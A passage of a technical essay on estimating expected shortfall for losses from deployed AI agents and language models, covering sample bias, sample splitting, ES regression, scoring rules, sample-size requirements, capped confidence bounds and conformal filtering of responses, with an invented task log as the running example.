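Guessing c too high is safer than guessing it too low. The slope of F is never more than 1, so overshooting VaR by $10 raises the bound by at most $10. Below VaR, the slope can be as steep as −β/(1 − β), which is −99 at β = 0.99, so undershooting by $10 could raise the bound by as much as $990.

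The bound requires the true expected excess, but an operator has only a sample. Let Fₙ(c) be F(c) with the expectation replaced by the average over n logged cases. Shapiro (2003) notes that sample averages are unbiased for any fixed decision, so Fₙ(c) is an unbiased estimate of F(c) when c is chosen in advance. In a particular sample, however, Fₙ(c) may be below F(c), and even below the true ES.

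### Minimising on the sample gives too low an answer

Choosing c to minimise Fₙ on the same sample introduces a bias. Let c* be the true VaR. In every sample, the minimum of Fₙ is at most Fₙ(c*), because c* is one of the values that the minimisation could have chosen. Averaging over all possible samples gives

E[min Fₙ(c)] ≤ E[Fₙ(c*)] = F(c*) = ES.

The expected value of the sample minimum is at most the minimum of the expected objective, so the estimate is too low on average unless the same c is optimal in essentially every sample.

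A pass/fail test shows how large the bias can be. Suppose a system fails on 1% of tasks, each failure counts as a loss of 1, and an evaluator runs 100 tasks. At β = 0.99 the true ES is 1. The sample's tail is its single worst task, so the estimate is 1 if any task fails and 0 otherwise. 63% of samples contain at least one failure, so the estimate averages 0.63.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's first experiments, where they could check their results against an exact answer, show the same tendency. At β = 0.99, nine of their ten estimates were too low, the worst by 8%. They used the simulated data to choose both the portfolio and c, which gave the minimisation more freedom to fit chance features of the data than choosing c alone.

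*Stochastic approximation of CVaR-based variational inequalities* (2020) describes the minimised estimate as biased but consistent, so it approaches the true ES as the sample grows. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) says that the formula provides an unbiased estimator, which is true for a fixed c but not for the minimum over c on the same data. For losses between 0 and B, Levy and colleagues prove that the bias is at most a constant times B/√(n(1 − β)). Here n(1 − β) is the number of cases in the tail, which is only ten for a log of 1,000 tasks at β = 0.99.

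In practice the bias may be a minor part of the error. Suppose the invented log's proportions were the true probabilities, and an operator drew many new logs of 1,000 tasks each. At β = 0.99, the bias would be only about $2 on a true ES of $5,450. But 37% of the logs would contain no $50,000 loss, and their estimates could not exceed $1,000. The other logs would offset these low estimates on average, so the bias would be small even though the estimate from a single log could be far from the true ES.

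Choosing between versions of a system makes this problem much worse. Suppose the operator tests five versions, each on its own 1,000 tasks, and keeps the one with the lowest estimated ES. If all five have the loss distribution just described, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them, by chance, has no $50,000 loss in its test. The chosen version would then have an estimated ES of at most $1,000, even though it is no safer than the others.

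Noise in the losses biases the estimate in the opposite direction, and the two biases needn't cancel. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* applies ES to the squared average error in each of several environments. Small or noisy environments tend to have inflated squared averages, so they may land in the tail even when their true errors are small. Harm scores from an erratic judge would behave similarly, even if the judge's errors averaged zero on each case.

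### Choosing c on one half of the data

Sample splitting removes the downward bias. Divide the log at random into two halves, find the best threshold ĉ on the first, and compute on the second

ĉ + (average of max(L − ĉ, 0) on the second half) / (1 − β).

The second half played no part in choosing ĉ, so for that purpose ĉ is a fixed number. The result is an unbiased estimate of F(ĉ), and F(ĉ) is at least ES. The split estimate is therefore too high on average, or exactly right. Together with the minimised estimate it brackets the truth:

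E[minimised estimate] ≤ ES ≤ E[split estimate].

Only the averages obey this rule. Suppose a random split of the invented log puts the following tasks in each half:

| Half | Lost $0 | Lost $100 | Lost $1,000 | Lost $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 490 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 490 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

At β = 0.99, each half has five tasks in its tail, and the best c is $100 in both. Evaluating that threshold on the second half gives 100 + (2 × 900 + 49,900) / 5 = $10,440. Swapping the halves gives $460. The average of the two is $5,450, the same as the estimate before the split. A single split can produce a figure far below the true ES, even though the method overestimates ES on average. Swapping the halves and averaging is sensible, but it cannot make up for having only one large loss in the data.

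The halves must also be independent. If one fault caused twenty harmful messages in the same session, splitting by message would probably put some in each half. Splitting by session avoids this. If the same user's sessions tend to fail together, the data must be split by user instead.

Splitting the data is most useful when the operator chooses a system's settings as well as the threshold c. The operator picks the version and c on the first half, then evaluates them together on the second. On average, the resulting estimate is at least the ES of the chosen version. In the example of five versions, a test of the winner on fresh data would not be biased in its favour.

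*Non-asymptotic confidence bounds for the optimal value of a stochastic program* (Guigues, Juditsky and Nemirovski, 2016) shows that, for convex problems, the minimum computed on a sample can be close to the true minimum even when there are many settings to choose. The settings that produce the sample minimum may still perform badly, because in some problems the sample size needed to find good settings grows in proportion to the number of settings. The sample minimum then estimates the ES of the best possible settings and makes the chosen ones look safer than they are.

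Guigues and colleagues also turn the sample minimum into a confidence interval without splitting the data. Their interval requires large deviations to be about as rare as under a normal distribution, and constants that describe the size of those deviations. They know of no general procedure for finding the constants. Heavy-tailed losses, where single events can dominate the average, fail the first requirement. I don't expect anyone to find trustworthy constants for a newly deployed agent.

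### The worst reweighting of the cases

ES can also be written as a maximum, known as the dual form. An ordinary average gives each of n cases the weight 1/n. ES is the largest weighted average loss possible when the weights qᵢ can differ but must be nonnegative, add up to 1, and each be at most 1/(n(1 − β)). Levy and colleagues use the dual form to train models that perform well across different parts of a population.

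Each task in the log starts with a weight of 1/1,000, and at β = 0.99 the cap is 1/10. The worst reweighting puts a weight of 1/10 on each of the ten worst tasks, which gives an expected shortfall of $5,450.

The proof takes one line. For any permitted weights and any c,

Σqᵢ Lᵢ = c + Σqᵢ(Lᵢ − c) ≤ c + Σ max(Lᵢ − c, 0) / (n(1 − β)) = Fₙ(c).

The inequality holds because replacing Lᵢ − c with the excess cannot lower the sum, and neither can then replacing qᵢ with its cap. Every permitted reweighting therefore gives an average no larger than Fₙ(c) at any threshold c. Putting the maximum allowed weight on the worst cases gives the tail average, which is also the minimum of Fₙ, so the largest reweighted average equals that minimum. So any permitted weights give a lower bound on the log's ES, and any threshold gives an upper bound.

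The dual form shows that ES at β = 0.99 is also an upper bound on the average loss of any group that makes up at least 1% of cases, even a group nobody thought to look for. ES also bounds the average loss if the mix of tasks changes, as long as no kind of task becomes more than 100 times as common. If tasks like the $50,000 one went from 0.1% of use to 10% and the rest shrank in proportion, the mean loss would rise from $55.50 to about $5,005, still below the ES of $5,450. If they went to 20%, they would be 200 times as common, so the bound would no longer apply, and the mean would exceed $10,000.

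A hundredfold change is extreme for most systems. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) considers a milder version in which only a share ε of the total weight can move. The worst average is then (1 − ε) times the mean plus ε times ES. For the log, with ε = 0.1, this is about $595 a task.

All these guarantees apply only to cases that already have some weight. A kind of failure that never appears in the log has zero weight, so multiplying its weight by a hundred has no effect.

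## Quantile regression and expected shortfall that depends on the input

A single ES figure for a deployed system mixes very different kinds of use. An operator who is deciding which tasks need human approval would rather know the tail average for each task type, user group or set of tools. Suppose that in 200 of the 1,000 tasks in the invented log the agent had access to payments, and that the large losses all happened there:

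| Tasks | Lost $0 | Lost $100 | Lost $1,000 | Lost $50,000 | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with payment access | 190 | 5 | 4 | 1 | $1,000 | $25,500 |
| 800 without | 790 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $100 | $100 |
| All 1,000 | 980 | 15 | 4 | 1 | $100 | $5,450 |

At β = 0.99, the overall ES of $5,450 is far too low for tasks with payment access and more than 50 times too high for the others.

With two groups, the operator can apply the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula to each. But ten task types, five user groups and two levels of tool access make 100 combinations. A log of 10,000 tasks has 100 cases in its worst 1%, or about one per combination. The usual remedy is regression, which fits one function of the features (recorded facts about each task, such as its type) to all the data.

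Fitting VaR alone could miss differences between groups in the tail beyond it. He, Tan and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Estimation and Inference for Expected Shortfall Regression with Many Regressors*, studied a blood marker of iron deficiency in 1,689 American women. At β = 0.75, VaR was only 0.31 mg/L higher for Asian women than for white women, and the 95% interval included zero. ES was 2.34 mg/L higher, with an interval from 0.59 to 4.09.

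### Pinball loss

Quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978, fits a quantile by minimising the pinball loss. For a loss L and a threshold c, let u = L − c. The pinball loss is

ρ(u) = βu if u ≥ 0, and (1 − β)|u| if u < 0.

At β = 0.99, the penalty for each dollar by which a loss exceeds c is 99 times the penalty for each dollar by which it falls short. The average penalty is smallest when about 1% of losses lie above c, which makes c the VaR.

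The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula contains the same function. For any single loss,

c + max(L − c, 0) / (1 − β) = L + ρ(L − c) / (1 − β).

If L is below c, both sides equal c. If L is at or above c, both equal (L − βc) / (1 − β). Averaging over all cases gives

F(c) = E[L] + E[ρ(L − c)] / (1 − β).

The mean loss E[L] does not depend on c, so minimising F over c is the same as quantile regression with no features. ES is therefore the mean loss plus 1/(1 − β) times the smallest possible average pinball loss. In the full log, the mean loss is $55.50 and the average pinball loss at c = $100 is $53.945. Dividing the average pinball loss by 0.01 and adding the mean loss gives $5,450 again.

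He and colleagues credit the lower-tail form of the identity to Bassett, Koenker and Kordas (2004). *Estimation of the Risk Measure under a Nuisance Autoregression* (2026) applies the identity to a series in which each value depends partly on earlier ones. The method subtracts the predictable part and estimates ES from the minimised pinball loss of what remains.

### Letting the threshold depend on the features

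The natural extension replaces c with a function c(x) of the features x and minimises the same average. The best c(x) is the VaR for tasks with features x. The minimum is a single number, the average of the conditional ES over all tasks, rather than a function of x.

In the log, the best thresholds are $1,000 with payment access and $100 without, and the minimum is 0.2 × $25,500 + 0.8 × $100 = $5,180. This is the weighted average of the two groups' ES. It differs from the overall ES because separate thresholds select the worst 1% of each group, which is two tasks with payment access and eight without. The overall ES uses the worst ten tasks regardless of group, and at least five of those had payment access.

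Getting the ES function takes one more step. For each task, compute the quantity inside the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula,

Z = c(x) + max(L − c(x), 0) / (1 − β).

If c(x) is the true VaR, the mean of Z among tasks with features x is the ES for those tasks. A second regression, of Z on the features, therefore estimates ES as a function of x. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) justifies estimating the quantile first by noting that ES is just an expected value once the quantile is fixed.

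Small errors in the fitted threshold have little effect on the estimate, because F is flat near its minimum when losses are continuous. A fairly large error may also be tolerable. If the threshold for payment tasks were $100 instead of $1,000, the mean of Z would be $26,850, about 5% too high.

The noise in Z is a bigger problem. For 199 of the 200 payment tasks, Z is $1,000. For the task that lost $50,000, it is $4,901,000, because the formula multiplies the excess by 100. The average is $25,500, as it should be, but nearly all of it comes from that one task.

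### Why ES has no scoring rule of its own

Ordinary regression can target the mean directly because the mean minimises expected squared error, and quantile regression can target VaR because VaR minimises expected pinball loss. No such loss function exists for ES, so ES regression needs the extra step.

A scoring rule S(x, L) assigns a penalty to a forecast x once the loss L is known. It is strictly consistent for a quantity if, under every distribution considered, the true value of that quantity gives a lower expected score than any other forecast. Every elicitable quantity has such a rule, but Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that ES has none.

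The proof relies on mixtures. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable quantity, any mixture of them must have that value too. The expected score under the mixture is a weighted average of the two expected scores, so a forecast that uniquely minimises both also minimises the average.

ES fails this test. Suppose one agent loses $100 on every task, and another loses $1,000 on one task in 1,000 and nothing on the rest. At β = 0.99, both have an ES of $100. If each agent handles half of all tasks, the worst 1% is made up of the 0.05% of tasks that lose $1,000 and another 0.95% that lose $100, so the combined ES is $145. A scoring rule that gave a forecast of $100 the best average score for each agent separately would also give it the best average score for the mixture, even though the correct value is $145.

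The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula doesn't supply a scoring rule for ES either, because the c that minimises F is VaR.

### Scoring VaR and ES together

VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair, and Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, gave a family of scoring rules for the two together, valid under mild conditions. For a forecast v of VaR and a positive forecast e of ES, one simple member is

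S(v, e; L) = [v + max(L − v, 0) / (1 − β)] / e + log e.

The joint score's expected value is F(v)/e + log e. Whatever e is, the best v is VaR, because VaR minimises F. F equals ES at that point, so the expected score becomes ES/e + log e, which is smallest when e equals ES. The joint score therefore uses the VaR forecast to turn ES into a mean, much as the two-step regression does.

An unsuitable score can rank a wrong forecast above a correct one. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) warns that an inconsistent score may lead to "grossly misguided conclusions" about forecasts. If an operator scored ES forecasts by their squared distance from each task's loss, a forecast of $55.50 for the log would score better than the correct $5,450, because the mean minimizes the average squared error.

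Rare losses are still a problem with a valid score. Suppose two forecasters agree that VaR is $100, but the first puts ES at $5,450 and the second at $460. Their joint scores on the log are 9.6 and 18.0, where lower is better, so the first does much better. If the $50,000 task had cost nothing, the scores would be 8.7 and 7.1, and the second would do better. About 37% of new logs would contain no $50,000 loss, so a forecaster who ignores such losses will often score better until one happens.

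### Ranking forecasts or checking one

*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) argued that ES forecasts could not be compared by score because ES isn't elicitable. The joint score now makes this comparison possible, provided each forecaster also reports VaR.

A simpler reply is that checking whether one forecast is correct does not require elicitability, as Acerbi and Székely, and separately Davis, pointed out in 2014. An operator can count how often losses exceed the forecast VaR, and then test whether the average of Z, computed with that VaR, equals the forecast ES. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) tests ES indirectly by checking VaR forecasts at several levels together.

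Passing a traditional check is weak evidence that a forecast is useful. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, simulated 250 days of returns whose mean changed from day to day. One forecaster knew each day's mean, and the other knew only the overall distribution. Over 10,000 runs, traditional checks and comparisons between forecasters both passed the informed forecaster 87–94% of the time. But the traditional checks also accepted the less informed forecaster, because its forecasts were correct given the little information it used.

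A monitor that assigned an ES of $5,450 to every task in the log's population could pass an overall check, even though a monitor that took payment access into account would be far more useful. To detect the difference, we would have to compare the two monitors or check tasks with and without payment access separately.

Fissler and colleagues describe a strict comparison in which a bank's model passes only if the data show that it is better than a standard method. An AI operator could use the overall ES as the standard and require any task-specific model to beat it. The choice of score still matters because the joint family contains many scores, which may disagree on finite data. In the simulations in *Elicitability and backtesting* (2016), joint scores distinguished correct models from misspecified ones well.

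### Two-step regression with a robust second step

Fitting VaR and ES together by minimising a joint score is neither a smooth nor a convex problem, so He and colleagues use the two steps above, with VaR and ES each a linear function of the features. Because the second step is sensitive to extreme values of Z, they replace squared error with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a cutoff.

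Their theory assumes that losses vary continuously around the VaR and that the part of the loss beyond it has bounded variance. They tested the method on simulated data with 20 features. For the worst 5% of cases they used 20,000 observations, which puts about 1,000 in the tail. The errors below are relative to the size of the true coefficients:

| Method | Error with normal noise | Error with heavy-tailed noise |
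|---|---|---|
| Two-step, Huber loss | 0.130 | 0.484 |
| Two-step, squared error | 0.130 | 0.612 |
| Joint score | 0.130 | 0.581 |
| Two-step, squared error, true VaR known | 0.129 | 0.612 |

Knowing the true VaR barely helped, which confirms that errors in the first step matter little. The Huber loss did not increase the error under normal noise and reduced it by about a fifth under heavy-tailed noise. The code was also several orders of magnitude faster than the joint method. But even with 1,000 tail cases and a model of the correct form, the error was 0.484, which means the estimated coefficients were still off by about half their size.

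The Huber loss gains stability by giving the largest losses less influence, which is a drawback for safety work. In the example of the 200 payment tasks, Z is $4,901,000 for one task and $1,000 for each of the others. A cutoff of $1 million would reduce the estimated ES from $25,500 to about $6,000. He and colleagues let the cutoff grow with the sample so that this bias eventually disappears. In a small log, though, the method may treat the disaster the operator most wants to know about as an outlier.

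Two recent papers build on the same steps. *Renewable high-dimensional expected shortfall regression* (2026) adds a penalty to both regressions to limit overfitting when there are many features. *Expected Shortfall Model Averaging* (2026) combines several candidate models, which is sensible when nobody knows which features affect the tail.

### The i-Rock method

Another approach estimates the ES function directly with a single minimisation. Rockafellar and co-workers proposed superquantile regression, which chooses the coefficients that minimise a tail measure of the pooled errors. *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* shows that this method generally does not recover the ES function. In a simple example where the spread of the outcome grows with the feature, the true slope of ES is 0.5, but superquantile regression gives 0.704 even with unlimited data. The two agree when the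 spread is the same everywhere, which is unlikely for an agent whose tasks range from drafting emails to moving money.

The paper's own method, i-Rock (short for "improved Rockafellar"), uses the fact that ES rises with the level β. If we list the ES of one type of task at every level from 0 to 1, the 90% quantile of the list is therefore ES at β = 0.9. So i-Rock estimates ES at a grid of levels within small bins of similar cases, then runs an ordinary quantile regression on those estimates. The calculation needs only levels near the target, which avoids the most extreme and least reliable estimates.

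i-Rock assumes that ES is linear in the features but, unlike the two-step method, does not need VaR to be linear too. It also tends to give less weight to cases with a wide spread. In simulations where the spread varied a great deal, the two-step method's typical error was 1.5 to 10.4 times as large as i-Rock's, depending on the coefficient and the sample size. When VaR was strongly curved, the ratio reached 5.2, but only if i-Rock's initial estimates used a flexible model of VaR. With a linear one, both methods did badly.

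These are large gains, but they were measured against the squared-error version of the two-step method, not the Huber version, and the main simulations used levels of 0.8 and 0.9. The initial estimates become a serious weakness further into the tail. With one continuous feature and 10,000 cases, the paper's rule gives 18 bins of about 556 cases each. At β = 0.9 each bin has about 56 tail cases, but at β = 0.99 it has fewer than six. The paper's application to real data used 1.5 million births and studied the lowest 5% of birth weights.

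### Neural networks

Tail risk for an AI agent probably isn't a linear function of the input. For example, a tool may be harmless alone but dangerous combined with another. *Deep Neural Expected Shortfall Regression with Tail-Robustness* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) handles such patterns with a neural network for each of the two steps. The first network estimates VaR by minimising pinball loss, and the second estimates ES with the Huber loss.

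Their theory allows the variance beyond VaR to be infinite, so it covers heavier tails than the linear version does. It requires features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, bounded VaR and ES functions, and a fixed level. The functions must also be built from simpler ones that each depend on few inputs, or the amount of data needed grows rapidly with the number of features.

In their main simulation, with eight features and 4,096 cases, they estimated the average of the worst 10%. The Huber version clearly beat the squared-error version under heavy-tailed noise and was at least as accurate under normal noise. All the networks beat a standard local method that fits a straight line around each point. As in the linear case, the method did almost as well as a version that knew the true VaR.

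Yu and colleagues also applied the method at β = 0.99 to 647,829 monthly rainfall records from the United States. The method showed a stronger link between El Niño and extreme winter rain in southern California and along the Gulf Coast than a model of average rainfall did. The worst 1% of the records contains almost 6,500 cases, but the team still refitted the model ten times and averaged the results to reduce the effect of how the data happened to be split.

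### Too few tail cases, and too many zeros

Regression shares information between groups, but it doesn't add tail cases. He et al. say that both two-step methods and joint scoring perform poorly at extreme levels. Their guarantee for the two-step method requires n(1 − β)² to grow without limit, where n is the number of cases. In their simulation of the worst 5% of 20,000 cases, that quantity was 50. Reaching 50 for the worst 1% would take 500,000 cases.

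When a group has few failures, its estimated ES depends mostly on the form of the model. In a linear model without interactions, for example, payment access adds the same amount to ES for every task type. If the true effect varies by task type, the estimate for a rare combination may be badly wrong, and that combination will have too few failures for us to detect the error.

The zeros in most AI logs cause another difficulty, since all three methods assume that losses are continuous around the VaR. When fewer than 1% of tasks of each kind produce a loss, ES at β = 0.99 is 100 times the mean loss, so an ordinary regression for the mean is enough. The difficulty remains for a log like the invented one, where losses are common enough to make VaR positive but nearly all of them take one of a few values.

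### Estimates that cross

ES can never be below VaR at the same level, and it can never fall as β rises. Fitted functions may break both rules because each has its own errors. Suppose an operator fits straight lines to tasks with 5 to 20 tool calls, and gets a VaR of $100 plus $10 per call and an ES of $50 plus $30 per call. At five calls, the VaR is $150 and the ES is $200, which is consistent with the first rule. At one call, which is below the fitted range, the lines break that rule by giving a VaR of $110 and an ES of $80.

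If ES is linear at two levels and the spread varies, the two lines aren't parallel, so they cross somewhere. *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* therefore calls a limited range of features mathematically necessary.

Yu and colleagues prevent crossing between levels by building each level's function from the one below plus a positive gap. If the fitted ES still falls on the wrong side of VaR, they set it equal to VaR. This result is logically possible, but it could mislead the operator of an AI monitor, because an ES equal to VaR means that no loss exceeds the threshold, when the real problem was a poor fit. The operator should record how often the correction applies, since frequent corrections suggest that the tail estimates are unreliable.

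### Features outside the training range

The straight lines in the last example would also give an ES of $6,050 for a task with 200 tool calls, but nothing in the log supports that figure, because 200 is ten times the largest number of calls in the data. A neural network will also produce an estimate for such a task, but the guarantees of Yu and colleagues don't cover it, because they apply to the average error over inputs like those in the training data.

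An average error can also hide large errors on rare inputs within the range. If the ES estimate were wrong by $10,000 for 0.1% of tasks and exact for the rest, the root-mean-square error would be only about $316. Those tasks might be the ones in which the agent has the most authority.

A tool that the operator adds after fitting the model is harder to handle. Its feature was zero for every past task, so the data contain no information about its coefficient, and the least-squares problem in the second step has no unique solution. Leaving the tool out of the model means assuming that it adds no risk.

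## How many observations a tail estimate needs

Even a single ES figure for a whole system can rest on very few cases. At β = 0.999, a log of 10,000 tasks has ten in its tail. The estimate's likely error depends on the distribution of losses. The simplest analysis assumes the favourable case in which tasks are independent, the conditions of use stay the same, and losses have a finite variance, which rules out the heaviest tails.

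### The standard error

For a large number of cases n, the variance of the ES estimate is approximately

[variance within the tail + β(ES − VaR)²] / (n(1 − β)).

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. The denominator is the number of cases in the tail. The actuaries Manistre and Hancock (2008) explain in *Summary of “Variance of the CTE Estimator”* that the first term is what one would expect for an average of tail cases, and that the second arises because the VaR, where the tail starts, is also an estimate. In their experience, minimising on the sample biases the result downward, but usually by much less than the sampling error.

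The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives the same variance. Because F is almost flat near its minimum, the estimate behaves like an average of n values of VaR + max(L − VaR, 0) / (1 − β). The variance of the excess max(L − VaR, 0) is (1 − β) times the expression in square brackets. Dividing by (1 − β)² and by n gives the variance of the estimate.

Earlier proofs that the estimate's error is approximately normal in large samples required a smooth, positive density at the VaR. *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall* (Zwingmann and Holzmann, 2016) requires only that the distribution be continuous and strictly increasing there, with finite variance in the tail. Logs with many ties fail to meet even that condition. The formula still works for the invented log of 1,000 tasks at β = 0.99, because only one threshold, $100, minimises F. At β = 0.98 every threshold from $0 to $100 minimises F, and the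 error no longer follows a normal distribution even in large samples.

### What ten tail cases can tell

If n = 10,000, β = 0.999 and losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $100, VaR is $691 and ES is $791. The standard deviation of losses within the tail and the gap between ES and VaR are both $100. The variance of the ES estimate is (10,000 + 0.999 × 10,000) / 10, or about 2,000, so the standard error is $45. That is about 6% of ES, a surprisingly small error for ten tail observations.

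Now suppose losses follow a power law, so the chance of a loss above x is proportional to x^(−a). The exponent a, called the tail index, is smaller for heavier tails. With a = 2.5 and a smallest loss of $100, VaR is $1,585 and ES is $2,642. The standard deviation within the tail is $2,363, and the standard error is $818, about 31% of ES.

The same calculation for other tails, all at β = 0.999, shows how much the answer depends on the tail index:

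| Loss distribution | Standard error with 10,000 tasks | Tasks needed for a standard error of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6% | 12,800 |
| Power law, a = 4 | 14% | 75,000 |
| Power law, a = 3 | 21% | 178,000 |
| Power law, a = 2.5 | 31% | 384,000 |
| Power law, a = 2.1 | 71% | 2 million |

The number of tasks needed therefore depends on which row applies. An operator rarely knows this, and ten tail cases are too few to find out.

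*Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) notes that, for heavy tails and high levels, the error in VaR is typically much smaller than the error in ES. In the example with a = 2.5, the standard error of VaR is about 13%.

An operator who already knows the VaR could estimate expected shortfall by adding up the losses above it and dividing by the expected number of tail cases, but Zwingmann and Holzmann point out that this can increase the variance. In the exponential example, it would raise the standard error from 6% to 32%, because the number of losses above a fixed VaR varies around ten from one log to the next. Averaging exactly the ten worst losses avoids that source of noise.

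### A log that missed its worst loss

Suppose the proportions in the invented log are the true probabilities, so that one task in 1,000 loses $50,000. For a log of 1,000 tasks at β = 0.99, the standard error is $4,990 on an ES of $5,450. Almost all of that error comes from variation in how many times the $50,000 loss occurs. Reducing the standard error to 10% of ES would take about 84,000 tasks, by which point the operator would have lost about $4.2 million to about 84 of these failures.

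In practice the operator has to calculate the standard error from the log. If the $50,000 task had cost nothing, the estimated ES would be $460, and the estimated standard error would drop from $4,990 to $180. Adding two standard errors to the estimate gives about $820, less than a sixth of the true ES. Since 37% of logs would contain no $50,000 loss, such underestimates would be common, and the operator couldn't detect them from the log.

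Bootstrapping has the same weakness. It builds many new logs by sampling tasks with replacement from the original log, recalculates ES for each, and uses the spread of the results to estimate the sampling error. A loss missing from the original log is therefore missing from every new log. If the original log lacks the $50,000 task, no new log can have an ES above $1,000, so a nominal 95% upper confidence bound would be too low at least 37% of the time.

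Choosing which tasks to test can help more than a better formula. In the version of the log where every large loss happened on a task with payment access, those tasks were a fifth of the total, and one in 200 of them lost $50,000. A test of 1,000 tasks with payment access would have only a 0.7% chance of missing that kind of loss. The tester would then have to weight the results to match the real mix of tasks. This works only if the tester already suspects which kinds of tasks can produce large losses.

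### Bounds for losses with a cap

If no loss can exceed a known cap B, an operator can calculate an upper confidence bound that doesn't rely on the normal approximation. For continuous losses between 0 and B, Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

ES ≤ estimated ES + B · √(5 ln(3/δ) / (n(1 − β))).

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, take a different route. Let ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of logged losses at or below any given value exceeds the true share by no more than ε, and this holds for all values at once. The worst distribution consistent with the log therefore moves a probability of ε up to the cap. Its ES is

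(ε / (1 − β)) · B + (1 − ε / (1 − β)) · (average of the worst 1 − β − ε share of the log).

*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) restates the bound in this form, where the cap has weight ε / (1 − β). If ε is at least 1 − β, the cap fills the whole tail, so the bound equals B and does not depend on the log.

With 10,000 tasks and 95% confidence, ε is 0.0122, which is larger than the 0.01 tail probability at β = 0.99. The operator needs about 15,000 tasks before the bound falls below the cap at β = 0.99, and about 1.5 million at β = 0.999.

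A log with no losses shows how cautious these bounds are. A simpler method is available in that case. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of n clean tasks in a row would be below 5%, so the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/n. Each failure costs at most B, so ES is at most 3B / (n(1 − β)). The three upper bounds at β = 0.99, as a percentage of the cap, are:

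| Clean tasks | Thomas and Learned-Miller | Brown | Failure rate of at most 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 45% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 39% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 12% | 4.5% | 0.03% |

The simple count does best because it uses the fact that nothing failed, while the other two methods must also cover logs with many different losses.

Thomas and Learned-Miller found their upper bound significantly tighter than Brown's in most of their tests, but they acknowledge that it can be looser. Brown's bound changes less with the width of the tail. On a clean log at 95% confidence, theirs is tighter only when the tail covers more than about 7% of cases, which is much more than most safety work would consider. Brown's bound requires continuous losses, which a log full of zeros doesn't have, but adding a tiny random amount to every loss would fix that with almost no effect on ES.

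Because the Thomas and Learned-Miller approach limits the error at every loss value at once, the same ε gives valid bounds for the mean, VaR and ES at any number of levels. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses this to report several measures together without lowering the confidence in each. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives the bound as a special case of a more general method that bounds the ES of one distribution using the ES of another close to it.

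### Why there is no bound without a cap

The upper bound in the 2019 paper requires a cap on the largest possible loss but does not depend on the smallest. The paper originally stated that the bound did not depend on the largest possible loss, an error Thomas (2020) corrected in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*.

No better method could remove that need. Suppose a method gives a finite upper bound U on ES at β = 0.99 from a log of 10,000 clean tasks. An agent that loses more than 100U on one task in 10,000 and nothing on the rest has an ES above U, but it has a 37% chance of producing 10,000 clean tasks. The method would be wrong at least 37% of the time for this agent. The same argument works for every finite U. Assuming finite variance does not help, because this agent's losses take only two values and so have finite variance.

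With a cap on losses, the operator can quantify the remaining risk. After 10,000 tasks without a failure, a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000 is still possible. If the largest possible loss is $1 billion, failures at that rate could add 0.0003 × $1 billion / 0.01 = $30 million to ES at β = 0.99, even though the ES estimated from the log would be zero.

So the cap matters more than any other number in the calculation, and it has to come from outside the log. A spending limit that the bank enforces might justify a cap for an agent that makes payments, but it is hard to see what could justify one for an agent that can delete a hospital's records or publish dangerous information.

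A lower bound on ES needs only a floor on losses, and zero works when losses are never negative. A log can therefore provide strong evidence that ES is above some limit without any assumption about the worst possible loss, but it can't show that ES is below a limit unless losses have a known cap.

### Controlling the tail by filtering responses

Harm scores are usually capped by design, so they suit these methods better than dollar losses do. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use such scores to keep the ES of a language model's responses below a target. Conformal methods calibrate a system on rated examples. Here, the calibration sets only a filtering threshold λ and leaves the model unchanged.

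The model generates several responses to each of n sample prompts. An inexpensive automatic scorer and human raters both rate every response. The filter lets through only responses with an automatic score below a threshold λ. The loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among those responses, or zero if none gets through. Raising λ lets more responses through, so the loss cannot decrease.

For each λ, the method estimates ES from the human ratings and adds a margin for sampling error. At 95% confidence the margin is 1.645 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of max(L, VaR) divided by (1 − β)√n. This is equivalent to the variance formula at the start of the section. The method then picks the highest λ for which the total is within the target at that λ and at every lower one. In deployment, the system keeps generating responses until one scores below λ.

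The guarantee holds no matter how much the automatic scorer disagrees with people. A bad scorer only means that the system must generate more responses before one passes the filter. This is useful because automatic judges and people often disagree.

However, the guarantee requires prompts to be independent draws from the same distribution as deployment prompts, so it may fail when use changes. Human ratings must have an upper limit and vary continuously, and the automatic scorer's training data must be separate. The guarantee also holds only in the large-sample limit, because the margin relies on the normal approximation.

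Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring how often language models produce toxic text. Llama 2 7B generated 40 responses to each prompt. An existing toxicity classifier rated the responses in place of people, and versions of it retrained on biased data served as the automatic scorer. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78, depending on the version. The team used 60% of the prompts to choose λ and the rest to check the result. They tested levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and targets from 0.15 to 0.35 on the toxicity scale.

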